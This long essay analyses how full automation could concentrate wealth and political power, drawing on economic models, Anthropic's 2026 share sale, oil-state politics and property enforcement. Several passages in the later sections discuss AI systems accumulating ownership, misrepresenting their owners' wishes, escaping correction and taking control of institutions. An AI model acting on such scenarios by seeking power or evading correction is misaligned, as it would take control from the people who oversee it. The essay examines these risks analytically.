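The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. It equals the average gap between two randomly chosen households, divided by twice the mean. Trammell and Patel put the American figure at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The wealth of two random American households therefore differs, on average, by one and a half times mean household wealth. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own.

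If everyone held their wealth in a single fund that owned all the country's capital, the Gini coefficient for income would rise towards the figure for wealth, 0.75, as wages became less important. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Trammell and Patel expect a worse result, because poorer households tend to own the wrong kind of capital. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and cheap houses have little to gain from automation. Company shares have more to gain, and in 2023 American households owned them in these proportions:

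| Households, by wealth | Part of all publicly traded shares | Holding per household, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1 per cent | 54 per cent | 54 times |
| Next 9 per cent | 39 per cent | 4.3 times |
| Next 40 per cent | 6 per cent | 0.15 times |
| Poorest 50 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.02 times |

These figures give a Gini coefficient of 0.9 even if every household within a group owns the same amount, so the true figure is probably higher. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares.

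If dividends were the only income, a typical household in the bottom row would receive 2 per cent of the average. If it had previously lived on half the average income, the economy would have to grow 25-fold to make it as well off as before. A household without shares would gain nothing, however much the economy grew. But this calculation holds ownership fixed at 2023 levels. If wages faded over several decades, people could buy shares while they still earned wages. The fraction of Americans with no shares has already been falling.

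### Differences in saving and returns

If everyone saved the same fraction of their income after full automation, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and never lost a fortune, income inequality would settle at a very high level, with a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95. Trammell and Patel expect it to keep rising, because rich people have tended to save more and earn more on what they save. Piketty found that between 1980 and 2010, American universities with larger endowments earned higher returns. He thinks this is because a large fund can hire better managers and choose from more kinds of investment.

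Small differences in saving or returns compound into large differences in wealth. Suppose two people have equal fortunes that earn 10 per cent a year. One reinvests everything and the other spends a fifth of the income, so their fortunes grow by 10 and 8 per cent a year. The first fortune is 2.5 times the second after 50 years and 6.3 times after 100. The result is the same if both reinvest everything but one earns only 8 per cent. Faster growth widens the gap more quickly. If the return were 50 per cent, the same saving habits would make the first fortune 31 times the second after 50 years.

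Wages reduce these differences today. If the two people earned equal wages, and wages made up 60 per cent of their combined income, a gap of 2.5 to 1 in investment income would become a gap of only 1.4 to 1 in total income. Accumulating capital has also tended to limit inequality, because as rich people bought more tools, each tool earned less and workers earned more. Robots that can work without people would end this effect.

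In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income, but doubts that the share would approach 100 per cent. He says that would require either machines that replace people perfectly at every task or a stock of capital that outgrows labour without limit. Full automation comes close to meeting the first condition by definition. Even then, by Restrepo's formula, labour's share reaches zero only if the number of machines keeps growing.

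Albrecht doubts the second condition because investors need a minimum return. By the rental formula, if AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want 3 per cent for waiting, the hardware must earn 33 per cent of its price each year. Investors stop adding to the stock once additional machines earn less than that, perhaps because land or energy has become scarce. Capital's share of income might then settle at 70 or 80 per cent.

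However, most of that loss of value comes from new machines being better or cheaper. If 5 of the 30 percentage points are physical wear and 25 are falling prices, an investor who spends the same sum every year buys a third more machine capacity each year than the year before. Machine capacity could therefore keep growing faster than labour even if the machines' total market value never rose. Albrecht's basic model excludes this because it assumes that a unit of saving always buys the same amount of capital.

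A limit on the total amount of capital would not stop ownership from concentrating either. Albrecht assumes that all savers are equally patient. If some were instead willing to save for a return of 3 per cent while others wanted 5, the patient ones would keep buying machines until the return fell to 3 per cent, and the others would gradually spend what they owned. His objection is a good reason to doubt that labour's share would vanish, but a much weaker reason to expect capital to stay widely owned.

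### How automation enlarges fortunes

Automation can also concentrate wealth among people who save in the same way and earn the same return. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2021), in *Uneven Growth*, model households that each face the same yearly chance, *p*, of losing everything except their wages. In the simplest version, the return on wealth is

*ρ + pθα*

where *ρ* is the return that households want for waiting, *θ* measures how strongly they prefer steady spending, and *α* is capital's share of income after depreciation. Automation raises *α* and therefore the return.

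At that return, a fortune that escapes disaster grows at the rate *pα*. After *t* years, a fraction *e⁻ᵖᵗ* of fortunes have survived, and each has grown by a factor of *eᵖᵅᵗ*. Wealth here includes the value of future wages, so a household that has just lost all its capital still has some. The fraction of households with at least *w* times that amount is therefore *w⁻¹ᐟᵅ*. When *α* is 0.2, one household in 100,000 has at least ten times that amount. The fraction rises to one in 100 when *α* is 0.5 and one in 18 when it is 0.8.

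In this model, the long-run distribution of wealth does not depend on *p*, the chance of disaster, because rarer disasters also slow the growth of fortunes. Trammell and Patel's worry that a more stable world would preserve fortunes that wars and reckless heirs used to destroy therefore does not apply here. But a ruined household can rebuild its savings only because it still has wages. Without wages, it would stay ruined, and the worry would apply.

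The simplest version of the model makes wealth far more equal than it really is, so Moll and colleagues add risky investments and then simulate the automation of routine jobs in the United States since 1980. In the simulation, their measure of inequality among the highest incomes rises from 0.54 to 0.65, about three-quarters of the actual increase. This means that within any top income group, the richest tenth's share of the group's income rises from about 35 to 45 per cent. The match is less impressive than it seems, because they chose the amount of automation to reproduce the whole fall in labour's share of income, though automation was probably not the only cause.

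They also estimate that the return on investors' wealth rose between 1980 and 2007, while the return on safe assets such as government bonds fell, so people who kept their savings in safe assets missed the rise.

Obstacles to investing could even divide people into separate classes of capitalists and workers. Bond and Kremens (2023), whose work Edhan and Hellman cite, derive this division from financial frictions that affect some people more than others, in an economy that approaches full automation. Suppose that investing in machines returns 12 per cent a year, but fees and minimum investments leave small savers with 3 per cent. If everyone needs a return of at least 5 per cent to be willing to save, those who can get 12 per cent save and those who can get only 3 per cent spend everything they earn. The first group becomes capitalists and the second lives on wages for as long as there are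 any, although both are equally patient. If this is the main cause of concentration, better access to investments would help more than encouraging thrift.

### Private companies and Anthropic's share sale

Trammell and Patel expect the rich to keep earning higher returns, mainly because of their access to private companies. Much of an economy's growth comes from young firms that expand by taking customers from older ones, and these firms are usually private when they are growing fastest. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent by the time Trammell and Patel wrote.

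Economists mainly attribute this rise to the growing importance of technology and other intangible assets. A small investor can see how many lorries a firm owns but cannot easily judge an unfinished invention. If the firm explains the invention in public, it may lose its advantage. Large private investors can examine the invention in confidence, so they will pay more for a stake in the firm. Trammell and Patel expect the trend to continue, although AI might reverse it by making inventions easier to value or small savings easier to pool. They add that if a few people owned nearly everything, it would not be worthwhile for many firms to go public "to get access to everyone else's nickels".

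Edhan and Hellman formalise that last point. They define "breakaway" as the stage at which the people who own capital and AI workers save enough to pay for further automation alone. Suppose further automation costs 30 a year, owners save 40 per cent of their income and workers save 10 per cent. If total income is 100 and owners receive 70, they save 28 and need another 2 from the 3 that workers save. Once owners receive 75, they can pay the whole 30. The paper also finds that investors who expect labour income to shrink may start to rely less on workers' savings before breakaway, while those savings are still useful. After breakaway, investors would have little reason to offer ordinary savers a stake.

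Trammell and Patel gave Elon Musk's xAI as an example of a company closed to the public, since the sultan of Oman could invest in it directly but an American with a retirement account could not. The example soon became outdated, because xAI merged with SpaceX in February 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) and SpaceX sold shares to the public in June (Marketplace, *Who will score big from Anthropic's IPO?*, 2026). Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, went public on 19 November.

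Anthropic's history supports the claim that private investors get the fastest growth. Investors valued the company at 380 billion dollars in February 2026 (Quartz, 2026). In May it raised 65 billion dollars privately at a valuation of 965 billion (O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding*). The Associated Press put its value at roughly 1.75 trillion dollars after its shares rose 17 per cent on their first day of trading, which implies about 1.5 trillion at the offer price of 83 dollars a share. Allowing for the new money that investors put in, people who invested at the February valuation had roughly tripled their money in nine months, before the public could buy shares.

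Many members of the public could not buy at 83 dollars either. *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic had considered reserving up to 20 per cent of the offering for individuals. People who got no shares in the offering had to wait for trading to start, and the shares opened at 111.50 dollars (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*). A day later they closed at 88.91 dollars, a fifth lower. *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody's bragging about* (Tully, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic gave up about 20 billion dollars by selling below the first day's market price. That gain went to the buyers who got shares at 83 dollars. By 4 December, the price was about 45 per cent above the offer price, so even people who had bought at the opening price and held on were slightly ahead.

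Anyone with a fund that held Amazon and Google already owned a little of Anthropic indirectly before the offering. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of the company after the offering and Google 13.4 per cent. *Anthropic IPO opens retail access to AI at scale* (Randall, 2026) therefore exaggerates when it says the sale brought frontier AI to individual investors for the first time. Revell expects more people to gain exposure as index funds and retirement plans buy the shares.

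Trammell and Patel expect firms to stay private because inventions matter more and more. Anthropic's public offering is a problem for that forecast because AI developers also need an enormous amount of equipment. Zinner reports that Anthropic has commitments of about 900 billion dollars, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and expected to keep about 117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale. While AI remains this expensive, its developers have a strong reason to raise money from the public as well as from private investors. That reason would weaken after breakaway, so one offering during a boom is little evidence about the long run.

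Going public can also do little to spread ownership. The public offering sold roughly 5 per cent of the company for about 81 billion dollars, not counting the banks' option to buy more. If the buyers resembled existing American shareholders, the poorer half of American households got 1 per cent of those shares, worth about 12 dollars per household.

Employees did much better. Fortune reported on the day of the sale that it would make the average Anthropic employee worth over 40 million dollars. Trammell and Patel think such windfalls create inequality within a generation but also limit the importance of inherited wealth, since founders and early employees can become rich without inheriting anything. If AI systems founded and staffed new companies, the owners of those systems would receive this wealth too.

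### Inheritance, trusts and risk

Most people now save part of their wages and spend the savings in retirement. Their savings also pay for equipment that makes the next generation of workers more productive, so the young gain from the wealth of the old before they inherit any of it. Under full automation, young people would have little until their parents gave them something. Trammell and Patel therefore expect either much earlier gifts or an extreme wealth gap between generations, with people far richer in their last two or three decades than at any earlier age.

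A child's wealth would depend on how much the parents had, how many children shared it and what fraction the parents passed on. Suppose two couples each have $10 million. One couple leaves everything to two children, who get $5 million each. The other spends half and divides the rest among four, who get $1.25 million each. Today the poorer children might catch up by earning high wages, for example as surgeons. Without wages, they could catch up only by saving more or taking more investment risk, and an heir who spent the whole inheritance could probably never recover.

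Families who foresaw this would try to limit what their heirs could spend. A trust can pay descendants an income without letting them spend the underlying fortune, and AI trustees might follow such instructions more faithfully than people do. Charitable foundations could outgrow most families' fortunes. American law generally requires foundations to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year, but one that earned 20 per cent a year and spent 5 would still double its assets about every five years.

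The other long-run influence is how much risk people take. The Kelly rule tells investors to choose the investments that maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. Suppose someone starts with 1 dollar and can repeatedly bet any fraction of their money on a game that they win 60 per cent of the time, doubling the stake when they win and losing it when they don't. The Kelly rule says to bet 20 per cent each time:

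| Fraction bet each time | Average wealth after 100 bets | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | $2.70 | $2.40 |
| 20 per cent | $51 | $7.50 |
| 50 per cent | $13,800 | $0.03 |

Betting half gives by far the highest average, but nearly all of it comes from a few extremely lucky runs, and the typical gambler loses almost everything. Betting 5 per cent is safe, but the money grows slowly.

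Trammell and Patel apply this to a whole economy. If everyone saves at the same rate and can make the same investments, and some people invest roughly as Kelly recommends, the probability that those people own almost everything approaches 1 over time. This result is a mathematical limit and doesn't specify how long this would take. In the table, the typical Kelly gambler is only three times as rich as the cautious one after 100 bets. If the best investments are open only to the rich, the eventual owners must also have started out rich.

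### Countries without a labour advantage

For about 75 years, the world's poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel argue that this is because poor countries have many workers who lack modern equipment and methods. A sewing machine adds more to output in a town where most tailors have none than in one where every tailor already has two. Investors therefore have a reason to bring machines to poor countries, and wages rise when they do, if the country has the schools and institutions to use them.

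Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), whom Trammell and Patel cite, point out that this advantage disappears if capital is a good substitute for labour. A sewing robot that needs no tailor is equally productive in both towns, so cheap labour no longer attracts it. As a first approximation, each country's income per person would then stay in proportion to the capital per person it had at the start.

A poor country could still catch up by saving more, but only slowly. Suppose it starts with a tenth of a rich country's capital per person, and capital earns 20 per cent a year in both. If the poor country saves 30 per cent of its income and the rich one saves 20 per cent, their capital grows by 6 and 4 per cent a year, and closing the gap takes about 120 years. Minerals and sunshine would help some countries, but natural resources account for little of the world's income, and foreigners own many of those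 in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

This is a prediction about relative incomes. The poor country in the example would grow at 6 per cent a year, faster than most countries grow now. Its citizens would share in that growth only if they owned some of its capital.

### Human owners and the value of relative wealth

All of this assumes that people keep owning the capital. In *Dos Capital*, the AI commentator Zvi agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but says they also assume, without stating it, that humans remain the main holders of capital, make sensible decisions in a world of far more capable minds, and have their property claims respected however large those claims become. He thinks none of these assumptions is likely to hold.

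Trammell and Patel's own reasoning gives some support to Zvi's doubts about human ownership. If wealth flows to those who save the most, invest the best and stick to a plan, an AI system that could legally own property would be ideally placed to accumulate it, since it would not need to retire or buy food. Zvi finds it odd that Trammell and Patel discuss charitable trusts as future owners but not AIs. By saving and investing, AIs could come to own nearly everything without taking anything from anyone. Lawmakers could prevent this by refusing AIs the right to own property, though he thinks that would make it hard for AIs to trade and for the property system to keep working.

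A different objection is that ownership would hardly matter amid such plenty. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson asks why anyone would need to own robots if robots already met every material desire. He suspects the real worry is envy, because people judge what they have by comparison with others. He adds that anyone who expects envy to survive abundance should also expect demand for human company and human work to survive, which would give people something to sell.

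His question assumes the goods reach everyone, including households with no wages or shares. As Zvi points out, people without capital would depend on charity from governments or private donors. Supporting everyone in comfort would cost little relative to such an economy's output, so a very small tax could pay for it.

If someone did provide that support, the case against extreme inequality would rest on other grounds. Patel thinks it would be hard to justify the heirs of Larry Page, a founder of Google, owning whole galaxies even if everyone else had 10 million dollars a year. Zvi would happily accept that, and cites a review in *Nature* of many studies, which concluded that economic inequality does not equate to poor well-being or mental health. Those studies cover societies in which most adults can earn a living, so they are weak evidence about people who live on gifts. Zvi takes more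 seriously the objection that the owners of great fortunes can turn wealth into power.

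## Political power when the state no longer needs workers

Rich people can turn money into power by tilting elections, paying bribes for pardons or buying news organisations, a list that Zvi quotes from the investor Paul Graham. People without much money have had power because governments and employers needed their work. Full automation would remove that source of power even if everyone stayed comfortably off. Someone who lives well on an allowance from a dictator has no way to stop the dictator from cancelling it.

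### Work as leverage

States depend on their people for tax revenue, officials, police and wartime conscripts. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) attribute public education and wider political rights partly to this dependence, because a state that competes with its neighbours needs skilled workers and motivated soldiers. They think the same dependence helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within two generations. Even a totalitarian state needs people to run its security forces, and those people can refuse orders.

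Workers can also strike, and the damage depends on whether machines can replace them. In the earlier takeaway example, ten people deliver meals that machines cook. If the delivery workers strike, nobody gets a meal. Once machines can deliver as well, the same strike cuts output from 208 meals an hour to 200. In Restrepo's model of a fully automated economy, a strike by every worker reduces output by exactly labour's share, so when that share is 1 per cent, output falls by 1 per cent. A general strike today would reduce output by far more than labour's share, because most machines are useless without people.

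Workers could therefore keep a good income and still lose this leverage. If Imas is right about demand for human services, therapists and musicians might be well paid in an automated economy. If they went on strike, their customers would be disappointed, but the power stations and the police would keep operating.

### Votes granted under threat

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that nineteenth-century elites gave poorer men the vote because they feared revolution. The elites could have offered money instead, but a promise to keep paying was not credible because they could stop once the danger had passed, whereas the vote let the poor set taxes themselves.

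Suppose a country has 80 poor households that earn 50 a year and 20 rich ones that earn 300. In a democracy, the poor majority would tax all income at 40 per cent, the most that people will pay before they hide their income, and share the money equally. A revolution would destroy half the economy and divide the rest among the poor. It is possible only in some years, perhaps because the poor are organised only some of the time. If the poor care about future years almost as much as the present one, they compare these average incomes:

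| Outcome | Poor household's average income |
|---|---|
| No redistribution | 50 |
| Redistribution only in dangerous years, which are half of all years | 60 |
| Revolution | 62.5 |
| Redistribution only in dangerous years, which are three-quarters of all years | 65 |
| Democracy | 70 |

If workers can threaten revolution in half of all years, temporary redistribution is worth less to them than a revolution, so the rich have to extend the vote. But it is enough to prevent a revolution if workers can threaten one in three-quarters of years, and the rich then keep control. A better-organised working class can therefore end up with benefits instead of votes. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state.

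Britain fits Acemoglu and Robinson's account fairly well. Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Earl Grey, the prime minister behind the first reform, reportedly said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927. The Gini coefficient for income in England and Wales fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901, though they attribute part of that fall to a growing number of skilled workers. They accept that changing values, competition within the elite and pressure from the middle class also mattered, especially in extending the vote to women.

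Labour has no special role in their model. The poor have power because they can revolt, and automation would weaken them by making a revolt less likely to benefit them. If automated police ensured that a revolution would leave the poor with less than 40 per cent of the economy, they would do no better than the 50 they already earn, and the rich would not have to offer them anything. But an automated factory could keep running under new owners, so a successful revolution might destroy less than it would in an economy that depends on its managers and engineers.

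The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote away from the poor once they have it. Acemoglu and Robinson justify this by noting that excluding people becomes harder once they have formed political parties. The model explains why elites might share power, but because of this assumption it cannot show whether they would take power back after the threat had gone.

Garfinkel (2021), whose argument Trammell and Patel discuss, thinks automation would undo the conditions that made democracy acceptable to elites. In farming societies, the rich owned land, which a popular government could easily divide among the poor. Industrialists had less to fear, because a government could not split a factory into many useful pieces and because factory owners gained from schools that trained workers. They also had more reason to make concessions to workers, who lived close together in cities, could strike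 and served in mass armies. After full automation, schools would no longer raise profits, strikes and draft resistance would be pointless, and a large class living on welfare payments might demand far more redistribution. Garfinkel adds that states have existed for about five thousand years, but democracy has become common only in the last two hundred. That record is too short to show whether democracy will last.

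Fear of revolt may not have been the main reason governments extended the vote. Von Knebel (2026) reviews the research in *Tearing at the Seams?* and doubts that it was, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. That is weak evidence against Acemoglu and Robinson, since a crowd or a general strike can threaten a government without guns. Von Knebel finds better support for war as an explanation. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when governments wanted soldiers and higher taxes. Automation would weaken this motive too, because a state with robot soldiers would not need to bargain with conscripts.

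### AI income and oil income

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares an automated economy to a rentier state, one that lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxes on its people. A government that depends on taxing wages gains from schools, roads and fair courts because they make its citizens more productive, while one that depends on oil needs only to get the oil to port. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that live on income from AI to lose interest in ordinary people in the same way. They think the effect would be stronger than with oil, because oil eventually runs out and still takes some people to extract.

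Changes in government revenue could be an early sign that states are coming to need workers less. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies came to provide a share similar to oil's in those two countries, governments would have begun to depend on machines instead of workers.

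Governments have reasons besides revenue to look after people. Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom have stopped working, because pensioners vote. Pensioners are in a safer position than a whole population without work would be, since they have working children who also vote and expect to retire one day. But their case shows that people can keep a claim on the state after it stops profiting from their labour, provided that elections still decide who governs.

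### The record of oil states

Political scientists disagree about whether oil protects dictators. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, criticised earlier studies for comparing different countries, since something else about a country might explain both its oil dependence and its politics. They instead tracked each country over time, using data from 1800 to 2006, and found no tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy. They judged that at most eight of the 53 countries that relied on resources might have suffered politically.

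Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the result holds only until the 1970s. Most of the earlier years contain little information, because no country produced even 100 dollars' worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with it, or five times the rate if only countries with at least 500 dollars' worth of oil per person count as producers. Andersen and Ross also object to the count of 53 countries because, although many of them did become more democratic, countries without oil made much more progress over the same period.

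They attribute the change to who received the money. Until the late 1960s, a few international companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then almost every oil exporter in the developing world seized the companies' assets, mostly between 1973 and 1976. Rulers could then use the income to cut taxes and reward supporters. This explanation fits the timing well. It also implies that income from AI would be most dangerous to democracy if it went straight to the government, which is a problem for proposals that the state own the machines.

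There is less evidence about countries that are already democratic. Andersen and Ross studied whether dictatorships become democracies, not whether democracies collapse. Haber and Menaldo, in an earlier draft (2008), found no link between dependence on oil or minerals and the undermining of democracy. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with strong democracies did not.

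Norway is the usual example of a country that stayed democratic despite oil wealth. It had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil, and its national investment fund now holds more than 300,000 dollars per citizen. *Resolving the automation paradox* uses Norway as a counterexample to the fear that democracy becomes unstable when workers own little capital. But a commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and a country such as Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions made the difference. Norway is also an incomplete test of what would happen under full automation, because its economy still needs workers and most of its government's revenue comes from sources other than oil.

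Oman shows that people can do well materially without gaining power. Under an absolute monarch, its child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea, a dictatorship with similar resource income per person, still had an infant death rate of 109 per thousand in 2010. Oman's record is hard to reconcile with *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use and claims that most citizens of resource-rich states such as Oman, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela live in abject poverty. Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite for the mortality figures, attribute the generosity of Gulf monarchies to credible threats of revolt. If so, Omanis benefited from the same kind of threat that Acemoglu and Robinson describe, and a ruler with automated police might have been less generous.

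*Toward an Alternative Explanation for the Resource Curse* attributes the link between oil and dictatorship to imported labour. Many oil states have few workers of their own and bring in foreigners, which makes it easier for a ruler to buy off the citizens without giving them power. If this is right, the comparison with AI would be closer, because robots, like those foreign workers, would do the work without having a vote.

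### Gradual disempowerment

Drago and Laine are mainly concerned with governments and companies that neglect people. Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture together, without any AI system trying to seize power. Consumers and voters influence these institutions deliberately, but Kulveit and colleagues think people also have a less visible and more important influence, because none of the three can function without them. Once machines can do the work, firms that insist on human managers lose business, and states that insist on human officials and soldiers fall behind their rivals.

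Culture is the least obvious case. Harmful ideas have always spread, but those that ruined the people who believed them tended to disappear with those people. If AI systems could write about ideas, recommend them and pass them on to each other, an idea could spread even if it destroyed its human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that if people use one of these institutions to control the others, the others can influence it in turn, as when tobacco companies used their profits to shape both laws and public attitudes. Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would solve the economic problem but could leave citizens politically weaker. They would depend on the government's payments, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes. Their safety would then rest entirely on controlling the government, just as their leverage over it was shrinking.

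In the mild outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people grow richer while most economic activity has less and less to do with what they want. In the severe one, machines outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities. Both outcomes require that AI systems, or institutions that nobody controls, direct most spending.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the paper, doubts that this would happen. It points out that if machines earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Competition does not obviously change that, because an owner can let an AI system run a business without supervision and still keep the profit. The reply accepts that most people could lose power, but expects it to pass to a small number of owners, executives and officials. If AI systems reliably did what these people wanted, the people could ask them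 for honest warnings and agree among themselves to avoid a ruinous race. The writer guesses that, with reliable AI, everyone losing power is a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power.

This seems a fair criticism of the claim about humanity as a whole, but it offers little comfort to anyone outside the small group. The criticism also depends on AI being reliable. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario becomes more plausible if AI systems slightly misrepresent what their owners want. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions whether technological progress would be uninterrupted, as gradual scenarios assume. Mass unemployment might instead provoke strikes or bans while workers still had the power to enforce them.

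### Using the vote in time

Citizens of democracies would begin the transition with the vote, which the workers of 1830 did not have. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Trammell and Patel think redistribution would become easier while democracy lasted, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. Zvi expects massive redistribution if voters keep real control.

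But voters may not use that power for redistribution. *What is Work For?* (2026) notes that workers harmed by technology often support right-wing populists instead of parties that promise to redistribute income. It examines whether they do so because they value work for more than the money. Voters who want their jobs back may not be satisfied with payments. These findings come from an economy in which most people can still find work, and voters might behave differently if nobody could.

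*Position* recommends that governments pass AI taxes before they lose the incentive to serve their citizens. But by the logic of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a law that promises yearly payments has the same weakness as the promises of nineteenth-century elites, because a later government could repeal it once voters had lost the means to object. Giving people shares instead would make the promise somewhat harder to break, but only while courts protected the shares.

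Voters cannot take elections for granted. Von Knebel reports that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023, and that only about a fifth of democracies avoid breakdown once such a decline has begun. Automation did not cause those declines, so they show that democracy can fail even where the state still needs workers.

### The power to disrupt

Trammell and Patel see another reason for hope. They argue that real power may come from being either "necessary for production" or "sufficient for destruction", so people could keep the power to destroy even after their work became worthless. For instance, they worry that AI might let many more people make biological weapons. They suggest that, with some imagination, a society could spread enough disruptive power for people to demand a say in its laws, without letting anyone devastate the world. They compare this to physical fitness, which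 people once got from their jobs and now have to get from a gym.

The comparison overlooks that a strike works only if many people join it, so its force roughly reflects how many people have a grievance, and strikers can call it off without lasting damage. One person could release a virus, which would give the most reckless citizen more influence than a peaceful majority. Governments would also have strong reasons to prevent people from having such a weapon. Zvi cites Jan Kulveit's further objection that people's share of the capacity for violence would fall towards zero along with their share of capital, so their threats would stop working.

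Less drastic disruption, such as blocking roads or refusing to cooperate with officials, could last longer. A government that cared about its reputation or feared splits among its leaders might give way, but that would depend more on its restraint than on the protesters' strength.

### Governments and owners

Owning most of the capital would not automatically let the rich rule. Governments can tax companies, regulate them or take them over. In the 1970s, oil companies lost their assets to countries much poorer than their home countries. Governments can also seize AI companies' physical sites, although investors who expect this can put new money into other countries.

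In the same episode, governments took the oil income from the owners, and dictatorships with oil became more durable. A seizure therefore does not necessarily help ordinary people. It depends on who controls the government that carries it out.

Companies and governments might also join forces. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a worst case in which governments exempt AI companies from ordinary laws because they want growth and fear foreign rivals. The companies absorb much of the economy, including energy and logistics, and then become part of the security state because their technology is so important to defence. They could put pressure on a country by denying it access to AI, much as workers once did by striking. Elites who no longer needed workers or soldiers would have little reason to fund schools or a universal income. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely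 extreme. Companies could pressure countries this way only if AI stayed expensive and hard to copy, since a company cannot threaten to withhold something that others sell cheaply. But elites could lose their reason to fund schools or a universal income even if AI were cheap.

### Political structures after full automation

A democracy in which most people own capital would be the closest to what rich countries have now. Trammell and Patel favour spreading ownership of capital over paying everyone an equal amount, because equal payments would still let capital concentrate in a few hands. To last, such a democracy would need a way to stop patient savers from gradually buying out everyone else, and elections that still determined who commanded the police. Ownership gives citizens less leverage than work does, because a government can confiscate their robots and use them immediately, but it cannot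 force workers it mistreats to be inventive.

If the state owned most capital, it could avoid the concentration of private wealth and divide the income equally. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that this would be the simpler solution if income were all that mattered, and that large-scale investment might even be more efficient. But citizens would have no independent resources to oppose the government that paid them. State ownership would therefore need strong elections, courts and news organisations from the start, which Norway had before it found oil. The record since 1980 suggests that in a country without them, state ownership would help the ruler stay in power.

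A democracy could become an oligarchy without a coup if a few owners and officials gained so much influence that elections stopped mattering. The oligarchy would have to keep its members from turning on each other or appealing to the public for support as rival factions sometimes did in the nineteenth century. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that cooperation among a few dozen leaders would be fairly easy because they would deal with each other repeatedly. Such groups need not leave everyone else poor. Zvi expects most would redistribute something, but the recipients could not insist on it.

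Control could also pass to whoever directs the AI systems, regardless of who legally owns companies or holds constitutional authority. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who still sign laws but rely on AI to draft, interpret and implement them. If the politicians cannot check that work, the people who set the systems' instructions hold the real power, or the systems themselves do if nobody can correct them. Zvi thinks control by AIs is the most likely result. A human group could keep power this way only if the AI systems, especially those in the police and army, kept obeying it and no rival could change their instructions.

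## Enforcing property rights with automated police and armies

A court ruling in favour of a shareholder has little effect unless police or soldiers would enforce it if anyone resisted, so the value of ownership depends on whoever controls those forces.

The US Supreme Court commands no troops, so its rulings protect owners only if the rest of government obeys or enforces them. In April 1952, President Harry Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The court ruled in June that he had no power to do so, and he gave them back. In 1832 it had ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but Georgia ignored the ruling and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it. By the end of the decade, soldiers had driven most of the Cherokee west.

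### Producing and fighting

The economist Jack Hirshleifer studied what happens when nobody enforces claims. In *Anarchy and its Breakdown* (1995), he models rivals who divide their resources between producing things and fighting over them. A standard formula for such contests gives one side's chance of winning as

*p = aᵏ / (aᵏ + bᵏ)*

where *a* and *b* are the two sides' forces and *k* measures how decisive an advantage in force is. With forces of 60 and 40, the stronger side wins 60 per cent of the time if *k* is 1 and about 88 per cent of the time if *k* is 5.

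Suppose two equal rivals have 100 units of resources each, and the winner takes everything that both produce. Each keeps buying weapons until one more unit would shrink the prize by as much as it improved the chance of winning it. That happens when each spends a fraction *k/(1 + k)* of its resources on weapons:

| *k* | Chance that a force of 60 beats a force of 40 | Equal rivals' spending on weapons | What each rival ends up with, on average |
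|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55 per cent | 33 per cent | 67 |
| 1 | 60 per cent | 50 per cent | 50 |
| 2 | 69 per cent | 67 per cent | 33 |
| 5 | 88 per cent | 83 per cent | 17 |

If someone enforced the rivals' claims, each could keep 100. Hirshleifer concluded that an order without a ruler lasts only if extra fighting effort brings sharply diminishing returns and everyone earns enough to survive. Otherwise it tends to collapse, often into a hierarchy led by the strongest party.

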